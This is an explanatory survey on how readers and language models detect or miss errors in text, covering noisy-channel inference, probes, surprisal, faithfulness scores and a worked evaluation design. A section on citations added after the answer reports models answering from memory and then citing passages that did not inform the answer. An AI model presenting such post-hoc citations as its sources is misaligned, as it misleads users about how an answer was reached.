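Noisy-channel inference, in which a reader assumes that the writer made a slip, is the main rival to the good-enough account of human misreading. Many people take "The mother gave the candle the daughter" to mean that the daughter received the candle. They may have relied on what usually happens and neglected the grammar, or they may have worked out the grammar and concluded that the speaker left out "to". *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* notes that the source of such interpretations is still in dispute. (Bader and Meng's view, that people understand the sentence and go wrong when answering, is a third possibility.)

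Clark, Vigly and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-Rational Noisy-Channel Language Processing*, express the inference with Bayes' rule:

P(s | u) = P(u | s) × P(s) ÷ Σ P(u | s′) × P(s′)

Here u is the sentence the reader sees and s is a sentence the writer may have intended. P(s) is how likely a writer is to intend s, and P(u | s) is how likely a slip is to turn s into u. The sum covers every sentence s′ the writer may have intended, including u itself.

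For example, suppose writers intend to give a candle to a daughter 1,000 times as often as they intend to give a daughter to a candle, and they accidentally drop "to" once in 100 sentences. If a sentence literally says that someone gave a daughter to a candle, the odds that it contains a slip are about 1,000 × 1/100, or 10 to 1. In a fantasy story where people often hand daughters to candles, the sensible meaning might be only 50 times as common as the literal one. The odds of a slip would then be 1 to 2, so the reader should take the sentence literally.

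The formula leads to predictions that the good-enough account doesn't make, or makes less clearly:

| Change | Noisy-channel inference | Good-enough account |
|---|---|---|
| More slips elsewhere in the text | more corrections | no definite prediction |
| More odd but intended statements elsewhere | fewer corrections | no definite prediction |
| A sensible version that is further from the actual words | fewer corrections | little change, if the words still suggest the same event |
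| More time or capacity for the reader | corrections continue and may increase | fewer misreadings |

Gibson and colleagues (2013) found evidence for the first three predictions in people. They also found that readers more readily assume a missing word than an extra one. This makes sense because a writer who adds a word by accident could add any of thousands, so each particular addition is unlikely.

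In later work, Gibson and colleagues had native English speakers listen to sentences like the one about the candle. Across three experiments, listeners were more likely to adopt the sensible meaning when the speaker had a foreign accent, presumably because they expected such a speaker to make more mistakes. A defender of the good-enough account could reply that accented speech is harder to follow and leaves listeners less capacity to process the grammar, but the noisy-channel account predicted the result in advance.

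Noisy-channel inference may also explain why some sentences seem to make sense when they don't. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) examines sentences like "More people have been to Russia than I have". For each correction that people might plausibly make to such a sentence, it combines the probability GPT-2 assigns to the corrected sentence with the number of edits needed. The resulting noisy-channel probabilities helped explain how strong the illusion was. If this is right, a reader who accepts such a sentence hasn't necessarily failed to analyse it.

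Clark and colleagues built a program that makes these inferences word by word. GPT-2 supplies the probability of each intended sentence, and a separate component estimates the probability of slips such as a missing word, a wrong plural or a similar-looking word. The program tracks a limited number of guesses about what the writer meant. They ran it on 504 sentences from an experiment by Ryskin and colleagues (2021). In one example, a storyteller could turn any incident into an amusing "anecdote", which other versions of the sentence replaced with "antidote" or "hearse".

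With more than eight guesses, "antidote" was less surprising on average under the program than under GPT-2 alone, because some of the guesses were that the writer meant "anecdote". This didn't happen with "hearse", which doesn't resemble any sensible word. More guesses also made the program more likely to identify the intended word. This is the clearest contrast with shallow reading, since here a reader who does more work makes more corrections. It also means the two accounts can be combined, because a reader may be trying to infer what the writer meant but run out of capacity before finding the best candidate.

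Evidence from language models is harder to assign to one account. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) had models answer questions about plausible and implausible sentences while also doing arithmetic. When the correct answer was "yes", the arithmetic widened the accuracy gap between plausible and implausible sentences for every model, mainly by lowering accuracy on the implausible ones. The paper treats this pattern as consistent with rational inference, but a reader who had too little capacity to process the grammar and relied on plausibility instead would produce the same result.

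Written reasoning provides stronger evidence for correction. A model that reinterprets a condition in its reasoning, as with the "permanently infertile" rabbits in Jang and colleagues' study, has plainly read the words.

When no trace is available, an evaluator can vary how likely an odd statement is to look like a mistake. For the chess booklet, the evaluator could add spelling mistakes to other rules in one version and several unusual but clearly intended rules to another. If the model was correcting the stalemate rule, it should answer "a draw" more often with the first version and less often with the second. Spelling mistakes could also make the booklet harder to read, so the evaluator should include a question about an ordinary rule. If errors on that question increase as well, the result isn't evidence that the model was correcting the stalemate rule.

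The evaluator can also test different wordings of the rule. "Stalemate is not a draw" differs from the usual rule by one word, so a model might treat "not" as a mistake. A paragraph explaining why the club awards the game to the player who causes stalemate is much harder to dismiss as one. But it is also more noticeable, so the evaluator would need to compare it with an equally long paragraph that gives the usual rule and the reasons for it.

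### What happens before people answer

People's answers don't always show whether they missed an error or repaired it, but brain responses can help to tell the two apart. Ryskin and colleagues recorded these responses while people read the sentences about the storyteller. According to Clark and colleagues' summary, a word like "hearse" produced a large N400, the response to ill-fitting words, and a smaller P600. A repairable word like "antidote" produced a small N400 and a large P600. The P600 here may reflect the repair rather than grammatical difficulty.

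This result also affects how to interpret the sentence about the court and the "victim", where Sanford and colleagues found only a later response. A missing N400 doesn't mean that the reader's brain failed to respond to the error. To learn whether the brain responds to errors people don't notice, an experimenter has to separate the trials in which they reported the error from those in which they didn't. A response averaged over both kinds of trial could come entirely from the errors they noticed.

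Eye movements show where a reader looks for the problem. Clark, Levy and Gibson (2026), in *Readers make targeted regressions to plausible errors in reanalysis*, studied sentences that seem fine until a late word makes sense only if an earlier one was a mistake. Readers tended to look back to where an error would explain the late word. This supports the noisy-channel account, in which later words can make a reader doubt earlier ones. *Does Local Coherence Lead to Targeted Regressions and Illusions of Grammaticality?* adds that, on this account, the signal of an error should be stronger when a small change, such as "at" to "as", would repair the sentence.

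Language models offer a seemingly similar measure, surprisal, which is high when a word is unexpected. One might therefore use high surprisal as a sign that a model has detected a problem. *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty* (Timkey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well surprisal matches human reading difficulty. It compares the eye movements of 368 people reading difficult sentences with 409 surprisal estimates from many kinds of language model. One such sentence is "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion", in which "was" rules out the reading that the hiker found a dog.

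Surprisal largely predicted how much longer readers spent on the difficult word when they then moved forward, but none of the estimates accounted for the extra difficulty when readers went back to reread. Timkey and colleagues conclude that surprisal captures the routine building of a sentence's structure but not the effort of detecting or correcting an error in it. High surprisal at a wrong word therefore shows that the model didn't expect the word, but not that it will act on the error.

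Low surprisal can mislead as well. Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, gave ten language models short Dutch stories that depend on the word "again". In one, Megan eats a yellow pear but does not eat a green apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. This is incoherent, because she hadn't eaten one before. Human readers get through such a passage more easily when it has already mentioned an apple, which researchers call a coherence illusion. The models' average surprisal at the final "apple" showed a similar effect:

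| What Megan ate | What she did not eat | Final sentence | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| an apple | an apple | coherent | lowest |
| an apple | a pear | coherent | second lowest |
| a pear | an apple | incoherent | second highest |
| a pear | a pear | incoherent | highest |

The models were clearly sensitive to whether the story made sense, and surprisal helped predict people's reading times. But the extra apple lowered surprisal in the coherent stories too. Language models tend to give a higher probability to any word already in the prompt. This alone could produce the effect of the extra apple, without any illusion that the story was coherent.

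In one of the models, Takmaz and colleagues found 25 attention heads (components that draw on earlier words) whose behaviour differed most between the two incoherent versions. Switching these heads off changed surprisal in the three versions where an apple had appeared earlier, but not in the one where it hadn't, so the heads evidently responded to the earlier apple. They could be tracking coherence or just detecting repeated words.

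### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal state can test whether that state contains information missing from the answer. They usually use a probe, a simple classifier trained on the numbers inside the model to predict something, such as whether a question contains a false assumption. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the internal state contains that information in some form.

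*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) applies this to supplied evidence. It compares a model's internal states for statements that agree with its remembered knowledge and statements that conflict with it. The two groups formed separate clusters, which were generally more distinct in the later layers and less distinct when irrelevant text was present. The model's internal states therefore seem to reflect many conflicts, so when it answers from memory, a failure to take in the evidence would be a less likely explanation.

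The researchers then trained the models to pay more attention to statements that a probe marked as conflicting. Llama 3.1 8B's exact-match score on one set of simple questions with altered documents rose from 49.0% to 91.7%. But training on this kind of task could raise the score for other reasons, so the gain doesn't prove that the model had previously detected the conflicts but ignored them.

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, studied questions that people had posted on Reddit, half of them with a false assumption. He tested five fairly small models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. The scores below give the probability that a measure ranks a random question with a false assumption as more suspect than a random sound one, so 0.5 is guessing:

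| Measure | Score across the five models |
|---|---|
| The model's confidence in its answer | 0.49 to 0.58 |
| Asking the model whether the assumption is sound | 0.43 to 0.67 |
| Word counts from the question, without the model | 0.59 |
| The model's internal state | 0.69 to 0.78 |

The internal state contained information about false assumptions that direct questions didn't bring out, although not a great deal. Were the models noticing the errors and keeping quiet? To find out whether they would speak up, Wagner told Llama 3.1 8B to point out false assumptions, and compared this with giving the instruction only for some questions:

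| When Llama got the instruction | False assumptions challenged | Sound questions challenged |
|---|---|---|
| never | 0% | 0% |
| for every question | 74% | 57% |
| for a random 35% of questions | 26% | 20% |
| for the 35% a probe found most suspect | 42% | 14% |

When given permission to object, Llama challenged false assumptions but also more than half of the sound questions. A second model, Qwen2.5 7B, challenged 76% of false assumptions and 78% of sound questions. These results suggest that the models were poor at telling the two apart, not that politeness had suppressed their objections. If politeness had been the cause, permission to object should have led Llama to challenge mainly the false assumptions.

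*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) comes closer to showing that a model has the right answer and doesn't give it. The study tested Minerva-7B, an Italian model, on falsehoods about 25 facts, presenting each falsehood in five ways. When the prompt took the falsehood for granted and asked about something else, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?", the model accepted it for 18 of the 25 facts. When the prompt asserted the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model got one to four facts wrong, depending on the wording.

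The model therefore had the correct fact available in most of the cases where it failed to correct a falsehood. But the comparison changes two things, because the London question presupposes the falsehood and also does not ask for the capital. A prompt that stated outright that London was the capital of France and then asked for its population would show how much each difference matters.

Davide and Collovà then used a tool that translates the model's internal state into the words it is closest to producing. Minerva gave 29 wrong answers that the tool could assess, across all five wordings. In 25 of them, the true word ranked among the top ten somewhere in the later layers. The researchers removed the component corresponding to the false word from those layers and had the model answer again. Two people judged the results without knowing which condition each answer came from. Removing the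 false word's component restored the correct answer in 11 of the 25 cases and made the answer worse in three. Removing a random component or the true word's component restored none.

The researchers describe this as a model that computes the truth and suppresses it. The intervention shows that the false word helped keep the model from giving the right answer, but not that the model had detected a contradiction. A question about the capital of France could make "Paris" a candidate answer whether or not the model detected that "London" was wrong. Once "London" is removed, "Paris" may be the next candidate. The result is more consistent with the model failing to use knowledge it had than with it detecting a contradiction and not reporting it.

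Written reasoning gives more direct evidence of objections that a model leaves out of its answer. In Sathyanathan and colleagues' sample, models often expressed uncertainty about a false claim in their reasoning before supporting it. To test whether this comes from a tendency to agree with the user, an evaluator could keep the false statement but change who makes it. The user could say that the game was a draw, or say that a stranger claimed this and ask whether the stranger is right. If the model corrects the stranger but not the user, it can detect the error, and a tendency to agree with the user becomes a more likely explanation.

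### Information that a model has but may not use

The Minerva study also shows why a successful probe isn't enough to explain a wrong answer. Davide and Collovà trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones, and it was right 77% of the time. They then removed the component the probe relied on and had the model answer again. This restored none of the 25 correct answers and changed only three replies.

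A model's internal state at each word is a long list of numbers (4,096 in Minerva) that contains some information about almost everything in the text so far. A probe can learn to combine these numbers in a way that the model itself never does, so it may detect information that the model doesn't use. Similarly, a handwriting expert may be able to tell from a letter that the writer was left-handed, even though the recipient read it without using that fact.

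The probe may not be detecting what its designer intended. On another question set Wagner used, probes separated answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 to 0.99. But simple word counts scored 0.87, because the two kinds of question came from different sources and used different vocabulary. Much of the probes' success could have come from detecting the topic, so comparing a probe with word counts is a sensible minimum check.

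The Dutch study has a similar difficulty. A probe was 72% accurate at identifying which of the four versions of a story a model had read, where guessing would give 25%. The versions mention apples and pears in different places, so a probe could tell them apart by detecting the fruit, without any information about coherence. The researchers also chose the stage of the probe's training that scored best on the test stories, which probably makes the 72% figure too high.

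To show that a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the answer changes. If it does, that is good evidence that the model uses the information, as long as equally large random changes don't have the same effect. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use it. The Minerva probe worked best at layer 10, but the researchers removed its component only from layers 19 to 29. The model could have used the information before layer 19, or kept another copy in a form the probe didn't detect.

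An evaluator with this kind of access could test the chess example. The two booklets would differ only in one word of the stalemate rule, which would be "win" in one and "draw" in the other. The evaluator would run the model on both, then copy the internal state at that word from the "win" run into the "draw" run. If the model now answers that White wins, its answer depends on the state at that word. If it still answers "a draw", the evaluator should repeat the copying at later words, because the model may already have carried the information forward to them.

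## Scoring the results, with a worked evaluation

Most evaluators can't copy internal states from one run to another. They have only the documents and the model's answers, and they usually score these by measuring how much of each answer the documents support. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, describe a method that many later studies use:

1. A language model splits the answer into short statements.
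2. The language model judges whether the document supports each statement.
3. The evaluator divides the number of supported statements by the total.

Suppose a concert programme says that Beethoven's Ninth Symphony premiered in Vienna in 1824. A user asks about the premiere, and a model replies that it took place in Vienna in 1824. This reply contains two statements, one about the city and one about the year. The programme supports both, so the faithfulness score is 2 ÷ 2, or 100%.

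But many models have learned these facts in training and would give the same reply without reading the programme. They would still score 100%, because the method checks only whether the answer matches the document. If the programme had wrongly named Salzburg, the same reply would score 50%. The score can therefore show that an answer came from memory only when the document contradicts what the model learned. Scoring answers for truth has a similar weakness, as *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) points out for tests on geography.

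Es and colleagues tested their score on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. ChatGPT answered each question with the page and without it, and two people chose the more faithful answer. The score matched their choice 95% of the time. However, the pages covered events from after ChatGPT's training data ended, so it had little chance of remembering the right answers. The test was also easy, because a simple measure of word overlap reached 96% on the same questions, counting ties as correct, according to *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ispas, Simon and colleagues, 2025).

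The score also depends on how the model splits an answer into statements. In an example from Ispas and colleagues, the answer that Einstein was born in Barcelona, Spain, in 1879 becomes three statements, about the city, the country and the year. If the document says that he was born in Germany in 1879, one mistake about his birthplace produces two unsupported statements, and the answer scores 33%. It would score 50% if the city and country were counted as one statement.

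A model can get a high faithfulness score even when the document it is given isn't useful. *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (Ros, Pov and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on official documents from Cambodia. The model with the highest faithfulness score, 0.859, scored only 0.303 for factual correctness. The search system had found the right passage for only 28.5% of the questions, so a model could often be faithful to text that didn't contain the answer.

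Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used a different scoring package, DeepEval, and found that answers given with no documents scored higher for faithfulness (0.978) than answers based on retrieved documents (0.893 to 0.902). They explain that an answer with no text to contradict automatically scores highly.

The opposite can happen when a model rightly declines to answer. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports that the Ragas score counted both "I don't have that information" and correct arithmetic on figures from the document as unsupported claims. The score matched the author's hand labels on 15 of 20 replies.

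### Controls that leave something out

Removing part of the input can show how much a score depends on reading. In 2018, Kaushik and Lipton gave models only the questions or only the passages from several reading-comprehension tests, and the models often did surprisingly well. If a model scores 80% with the document and 75% without it, the 80% is weak evidence that the model read the document.

O'Hare (2026), in *The Copy Ceiling*, proposes a control for the opposite problem, in which a model gets credit for repeating the document. He tested ten models on 510 questions and measured what share of the expected names appeared in their answers. The average was 26.5% without documents and about 92% with them. He then scored a verbatim copy of the supplied text as if it were an answer, and it got 96.4%, more than any model.

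The copy's score makes the rise from 26.5% to 92% weak evidence of understanding, but it doesn't show that the models failed to reason. In O'Hare's example, the text says that Project A uses Module B and that Module B requires Component C. A model that works out that Project A needs Component C gets the same credit as the copy, because "Component C" is already in the text. The control is one researcher's proposal and not yet standard practice, but it needs no judge and takes almost no compute.

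Other recent scores use comparisons that prevent a model from succeeding by habit. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) pairs each question with one text that contains the answer and another that doesn't. The model has to answer when given the first text and decline when given the second, so it can't succeed by always answering or always declining. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) measures the use of documents only on questions where the model's memory is wrong and the document is right, so the model gets no credit for answers it could give from memory.

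### Citations added after the answer

A model can answer from memory and then look for a passage to cite that agrees with its answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this post-rationalisation. The cited passage may support the answer, or it may only mention the right word. In this literature, a citation is correct if the passage supports the claim, and faithful only if the passage also influenced the answer. A reader can confirm that a citation is correct by checking the passage, but this doesn't show whether the passage influenced the answer.

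*Cited but Unused* (2026) tests for influence with entity substitution. The evaluator replaces a value such as "Vienna" throughout the passages, including their titles, and checks whether the answer changes with it. The evaluator leaves out questions that contain the original value and discards cases where the model gives both the original and the replacement, or neither.

Discarding replies that give both values may remove the best possible reply, such as "the programme says Salzburg, but it was Vienna". A model that keeps answering "Vienna" may also have read the edited passage and rejected it. A model that switches to "Salzburg" uses the passage when it conflicts with memory, but may not have needed the passage when both gave "Vienna".

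Training a model to find correct answers doesn't seem to make its citations more faithful. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared three search agents with the models they were built from. The agents' training rewarded correct answers, but not citing the passages they had used. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the paper found no detectable difference in how often the agents and the original models added citations after the fact. In the other, the trained agent did so about 3 percentage points more often.

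### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Support scores and citation tests assess the answer a model gives. To test whether a model notices errors, the evaluator has to count false alarms as well as hits, because a model that flags everything will catch every error.

Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates how well a reader can tell distorted items from sound ones from how willing the reader is to object. It assumes that every item gives the reader some impression of being wrong. Distorted items give a stronger impression on average, but the two kinds overlap, so the reader needs a threshold above which to object. Two numbers describe the reader:

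sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

bias: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal distribution, in standard deviations. It is 0 for 50%, about 1.28 for 90%, and about −1.28 for 10%. A d′ of 0 means the reader can't tell the two kinds of item apart. A negative c means the reader objects readily, and a positive c means the reader is reluctant to object.

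Here are two invented readers:

| Reader | Distorted items flagged | Sound items flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53 | −0.51 |
| B | 70% | 5% | 0.52 + 1.64 = 2.17 | 0.56 |

(The sums use unrounded values.) Reader A catches more errors, but B is better at telling distorted items from sound ones. If B objected often enough to catch 90% of the errors, and d′ stayed the same, it would flag only about 19% of sound items, compared with A's 40%.

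Whether Reader A or Reader B is more useful as it stands depends on how common errors are and how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose 130 of 1,000 questions contain an error. Reader A catches 117 of them and raises 348 false alarms. Reader B catches 91 and raises about 44. A's 26 extra catches come with about 304 extra false alarms, which is worthwhile only if missing an error is at least about 12 times as bad as a false alarm.

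If a reader flags every distorted item or no sound ones, z is infinite. A common correction is to add 0.5 to the number of items flagged and 1 to the total number of items before calculating each rate.

These measures can also clarify earlier results. In Wagner's experiment, Llama's d′ was about 0.47 when it was told to point out false assumptions in every question, and about 0.88 when it got that instruction only for the questions a probe rated most suspect. With the probe, Llama caught fewer false assumptions but was better at distinguishing questions that contained them from sound ones.

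A change in c doesn't show what caused it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make one line look longer than another of the same length. The illusion affects what people see, but it can appear in the calculations as a change in c. If a model objects more often without discriminating better, an evaluator shouldn't assume that the cause is just reduced politeness.

### When better detection is only a greater readiness to object

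Kamas and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to Moses questions. They tried four ways to help people notice the wrong word, and all four increased the number of errors people reported. The table compares each with the same task without help. The d′ values are averages of individual scores, so they can't be recalculated from the percentages.

| Help | Errors detected | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
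| studying the fact first, with the key word in capitals | 70% → 75% | 3% → 4% | 3.09 → 3.11 |
| only looking for errors, without answering | 40% → 62% | 5% → 11% | 1.70 → 1.62 |
| putting the wrong word in capitals | 48% → 62% | 4% → 9% | 2.34 → 2.23 |
| first answering a question about what sets the impostor apart | 47% → 59% | 4% → 3% | 2.46 → 2.95 |

People who were freed from having to answer detected many more errors, but they also objected to more sound questions and were no better at telling flawed questions from sound ones. Only the last kind of help clearly raised sensitivity without making people readier to object, though the difference in d′ narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference was significant on A′, another measure of sensitivity, which also showed a small benefit from the capitals.

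This analysis also weakens Bredart and Modolo's evidence that focus helps people notice a wrong name. Kamas and colleagues point out that Bredart and Modolo's experiment had no matching true statements beginning "It was Noah who took...". Putting a name in focus may have made people more likely to reject any statement, including a true one.

Language models show the same problem on a larger scale. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) compares methods for making models challenge false presuppositions. Methods that did better on questions with a false presupposition tended to do worse on ordinary questions, because the models also rejected true presuppositions they couldn't verify.

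For example, Gemini 3 Flash, without documents, correctly rejected 93% of false presuppositions in questions about cancer but also rejected 67% of true ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.0. On simpler factual questions, it rejected 92% of false presuppositions and 26% of true ones, for a d′ of about 2.1. A test with only false presuppositions would have shown almost no difference between the two sets of questions. On the cancer questions, extended reasoning raised correct rejections to 98% but also raised wrongful ones to 78%.

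Wang and colleagues examined 100 questions that people had asked chatbots and found false presuppositions in about 13. When they weighted their results to match this proportion, simply asking the question was the best method, and telling the model to look for false presuppositions first was the worst. The 13% is a rough estimate from a small sample, and the weighting treats missing a false presupposition and making an unnecessary correction as equally bad. The first mistake may do much more harm than the second to someone with a false belief about cancer treatment.

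### A complete evaluation

The following example combines these methods, using invented numbers. A concert hall wants a model to answer questions about its programme notes, using five passages that a search system supplies for each question. The hall wants to know which of four models reads the passages properly.

The evaluator starts with 160 well-known facts from the notes. Each becomes an item with four versions:

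| Version | What the notes say about the Ninth's premiere | Answer according to the notes |
|---|---|---|
| original | it took place in Vienna | Vienna |
| near change | it took place in Salzburg | Salzburg |
| distant change | it took place in Lisbon | Lisbon |
| no document | there are no notes | none |

The evaluator makes each change in all five passages and removes anything that would give away the original, such as the name of the theatre. A few people rate how similar each replacement is to the original, to confirm that the near changes are closer. The evaluator also checks the rest of the notes for genuine mistakes and saves the five passages so that every model gets the same text.

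The version without a document is the closed-book check. Each model answers each question ten times in separate sessions, and the evaluator keeps the 120 items that all four models get right at least nine times. Every model knows these facts, so a missed error can't be due to ignorance. The items kept are probably more famous than average, which could make the models more likely to answer from memory, so the evaluator should report how many were removed.

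For the other three versions, the model first answers an ordinary question: "According to these notes, in which city did Beethoven's Ninth Symphony have its premiere?" It then gets the error-report question: "Do the notes contain a factual mistake? Answer yes or no, and quote the mistake if there is one." The error-report question comes second because asking it first would reveal the purpose of the test.

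The two replies are more informative together than separately. If the notes say "Salzburg", there are four main combinations:

| Ordinary question | Error-report question | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Salzburg | quotes "Salzburg" | the model used the notes and can tell that they are wrong |
| Salzburg | no mistake | it used the notes without checking them against its knowledge |
| Vienna | quotes "Salzburg" | it may have read the notes and overruled them |
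| Vienna | no mistake | it may have answered without using the notes |

The third combination is ambiguous because the model might have detected "Salzburg" only when the error-report question made it recheck the text. If its first reply mentions both cities, it must already have detected the conflict. The evaluator counts that reply as correct and records separately that the model reported the conflict unprompted.

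The evaluator varies three factors: the change (none, near or distant), the position of the critical passage (first or third of the five), and whether the prompt warns that the notes may contain mistakes. This makes 12 combinations. Running each combination five times on each of the 120 items takes 7,200 sessions per model.

Sixty people do the same task. Like the models, they have the notes in front of them. They have no time limit, but they may not use a search engine or a language model. Each person sees only one version of any item, and half of the notes they see are sound. They answer all the ordinary questions first, because they would start looking for mistakes after the first error-report question. They then see each set of notes again, with their own answer, and say whether the notes contain a mistake.

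Researchers should check people's knowledge about a week earlier, with the relevant facts mixed in among many others. Checking afterwards would be misleading. In an experiment that Kamas and colleagues describe, people who had read a distorted question later gave the wrong term as the fact 13.8% of the time, compared with 2.7% for people who had read the sound version. Excluding everyone who fails a later check would therefore remove some of the people the distortion had fooled.

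### Three patterns of results

The table gives invented results for three of the models, tested without a warning and averaged over both positions. Each d′ compares one kind of changed notes with the original notes.

| Measure | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|
| gives the city in the notes: original | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| gives the city in the notes: near change | 96% | 72% | 55% |
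| gives the city in the notes: distant change | 95% | 48% | 56% |
| reports a mistake: original | 4% | 6% | 30% |
| reports a mistake: near change | 10% | 78% | 34% |
| reports a mistake: distant change | 70% | 93% | 35% |
| d′: near change | 0.47 | 2.33 | 0.11 |
| d′: distant change | 2.28 | 3.03 | 0.14 |

All three models get perfect scores on the original notes, for both accuracy and support, so a test that used only those notes would have given the concert hall no reason to prefer one model over another.

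Model P's answer changes when the city in the notes changes, so it uses the notes and, by the definition used here, isn't reading shallowly. But it rarely reports that the notes are wrong when the replacement is close to the truth, which resembles the Moses illusion. Suppose a warning raises its reports of near changes from 10% to 40%, but also raises its false alarms from 4% to 22%. Its d′ is then 0.52, hardly better than before, so the warning has mainly made it report errors more often, whether or not the notes contain any. The hall would do better to correct its notes than to rely on Model P to find mistakes in them.

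Model Q gives the city in the notes less often, especially after a distant change, but it is very good at finding the changes. If it quotes the altered city in most of the sessions where it answered "Vienna", it probably read the notes but answered from its training instead, in which case better retrieval wouldn't help. The evaluator could tell it to give the answer in the notes and add any doubts, then rerun the test.

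Model R often answers from memory, and it reports mistakes in sound notes almost as often as in altered ones. We would expect both results from shallow reading. Suppose it gives the altered city 90% of the time when the critical passage comes first but only 20% when it comes third. Then it can evidently use the notes, but it makes little use of passages in the middle. If it detects mistakes no better when the passage comes first than when it comes third, it is probably copying the city without comparing it with what it learned in training.

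The yes/no replies are enough to calculate d′, but a model may say "yes" and then object to the date of the symphony, which isn't the mistake. The evaluator should therefore also report how often the model quotes the altered city.

### One attempt or every attempt

The percentages above are averages over single attempts. Someone who relies on a model every day may care more about whether it gets the same kind of question right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both average accuracy and this consistency on 544 questions that people find easy. The questions form groups of four similar versions, and each model answered each version six times.

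The best five of the 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would be right on all 16 attempts if it answered each of the four versions four times. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this stricter measure. Small differences between models also grew considerably. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind when every attempt had to be right.

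Suppose a model answers a question correctly in five of six attempts. Its single-attempt score is 83%. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six attempts, and five of them leave out the incorrect attempt, so the model's estimated chance of being right four times in a row is 5 ÷ 15, or 33%.

Most errors in *Humanity's First Exam* were about images. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model had solved the familiar version of a question or accepted a false premise. The researchers also selected questions that earlier models got wrong, so the scores don't show how often models fail in everyday use. The measure is still well suited to matched versions of a document.

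For a given position and warning, each item in the concert-hall test has three versions with notes, and each version is run five times, making 15 runs per item. A model that gives the city in the notes on 97% of runs, with its errors scattered at random, would be right on all 15 runs for only about 63% of items. If the errors all came from the same few items, that figure would be close to 97%. The evaluator should report both the share of runs that are right and the share of items that are right on every run, because the remedy for scattered errors is to ask the model more than once, while repeated errors on a few items are a reason to examine those items.

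People in the comparison group answer each item only once, so their results belong beside the single-attempt scores. Asking them again wouldn't measure consistency fairly because they might remember their first answer. Kelly and colleagues didn't measure consistency in people either, but they found that people make similar mistakes. When asked about an event that had never happened, three out of four people named a real treaty.

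### Analysing by item and by model

A model's 7,200 sessions come from only 120 items, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. The evaluator should average the runs for each version of an item, then compare the versions. To see how much the result depends on the choice of items, the evaluator can draw 120 items at random from the set, allowing repeats, recalculate the result, and do this several thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95% of these results is a reasonable margin of error.

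Kamas and colleagues analysed their experiments both by person and by question, because an effect that is large on average may come from a few odd items. In the early experiment, one question produced nearly all the errors for impostors that resembled the correct term only in sound. Kelly and colleagues found a similar concentration in language models. In 83 of the 122 groups of questions that at least two models failed, a single version accounted for at least half of the failures.

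The evaluator should also report each model separately. Four models are too few to support a claim about language models in general, and an average of Models P, Q and R would not describe any of them. Finding that near changes are harder to detect than distant ones for all four models and for most items would be much better evidence than a difference in the overall average.

### How such a test goes wrong

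The concert-hall test uses famous facts on purpose, but its altered notes should stay secret, because a later model trained on them could learn that "Salzburg" signals a trick. Kelly and colleagues published about a fifth of their questions and kept the rest private. An evaluator who does this can compare a model's scores on the two sets. If the model does much better on the published items, it may have seen them in training.

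Changing the city in one sentence might make it clash with the next, or make the question ambiguous. The evaluator can check whether the editing itself causes errors by including some notes with a harmless edit, such as "first performance" instead of "premiere", much as Longpre and colleagues did with alternative names. People also need to inspect the items. Kelly and colleagues had 251 groups of questions that people could answer easily, but discarded 115 of them after an audit found problems such as ambiguity, an edit that changed the task or a wrong answer key.

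The instructions, or several versions of an item in one session, may reveal the test's purpose. The evaluator should use the prompt the concert hall plans to use and treat any warning as a separate condition.

A model used as a judge may rely on its own knowledge that the Ninth premiered in Vienna and mark "Salzburg" wrong, even though that is the answer in the notes. This error would occur only on the altered versions and would make a careful model look as if it had ignored the notes. Simple text matching can score most of the replies, since they are city names. For the rest, the judge should be given the expected answer and told not to use its own knowledge.

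The choice of judge matters most when the replies are long. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave different faithfulness scores but ranked the systems in the same order. A third judge, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed only moderately with GPT-5.1 on 220 examples, with a kappa of 0.35. Rankings may also depend on the judge. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, a stronger judge found many more unsupported claims than a weaker one, and its scores didn't separate the two models in the study.

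People should therefore check a sample of the judge's decisions from every version, including replies it marked as correct. Kelly and colleagues had another model review the answers their judge had rejected, and it classified only 3% of them as possibly correct. But that review left out the accepted answers, so it couldn't show how many wrong answers had passed.
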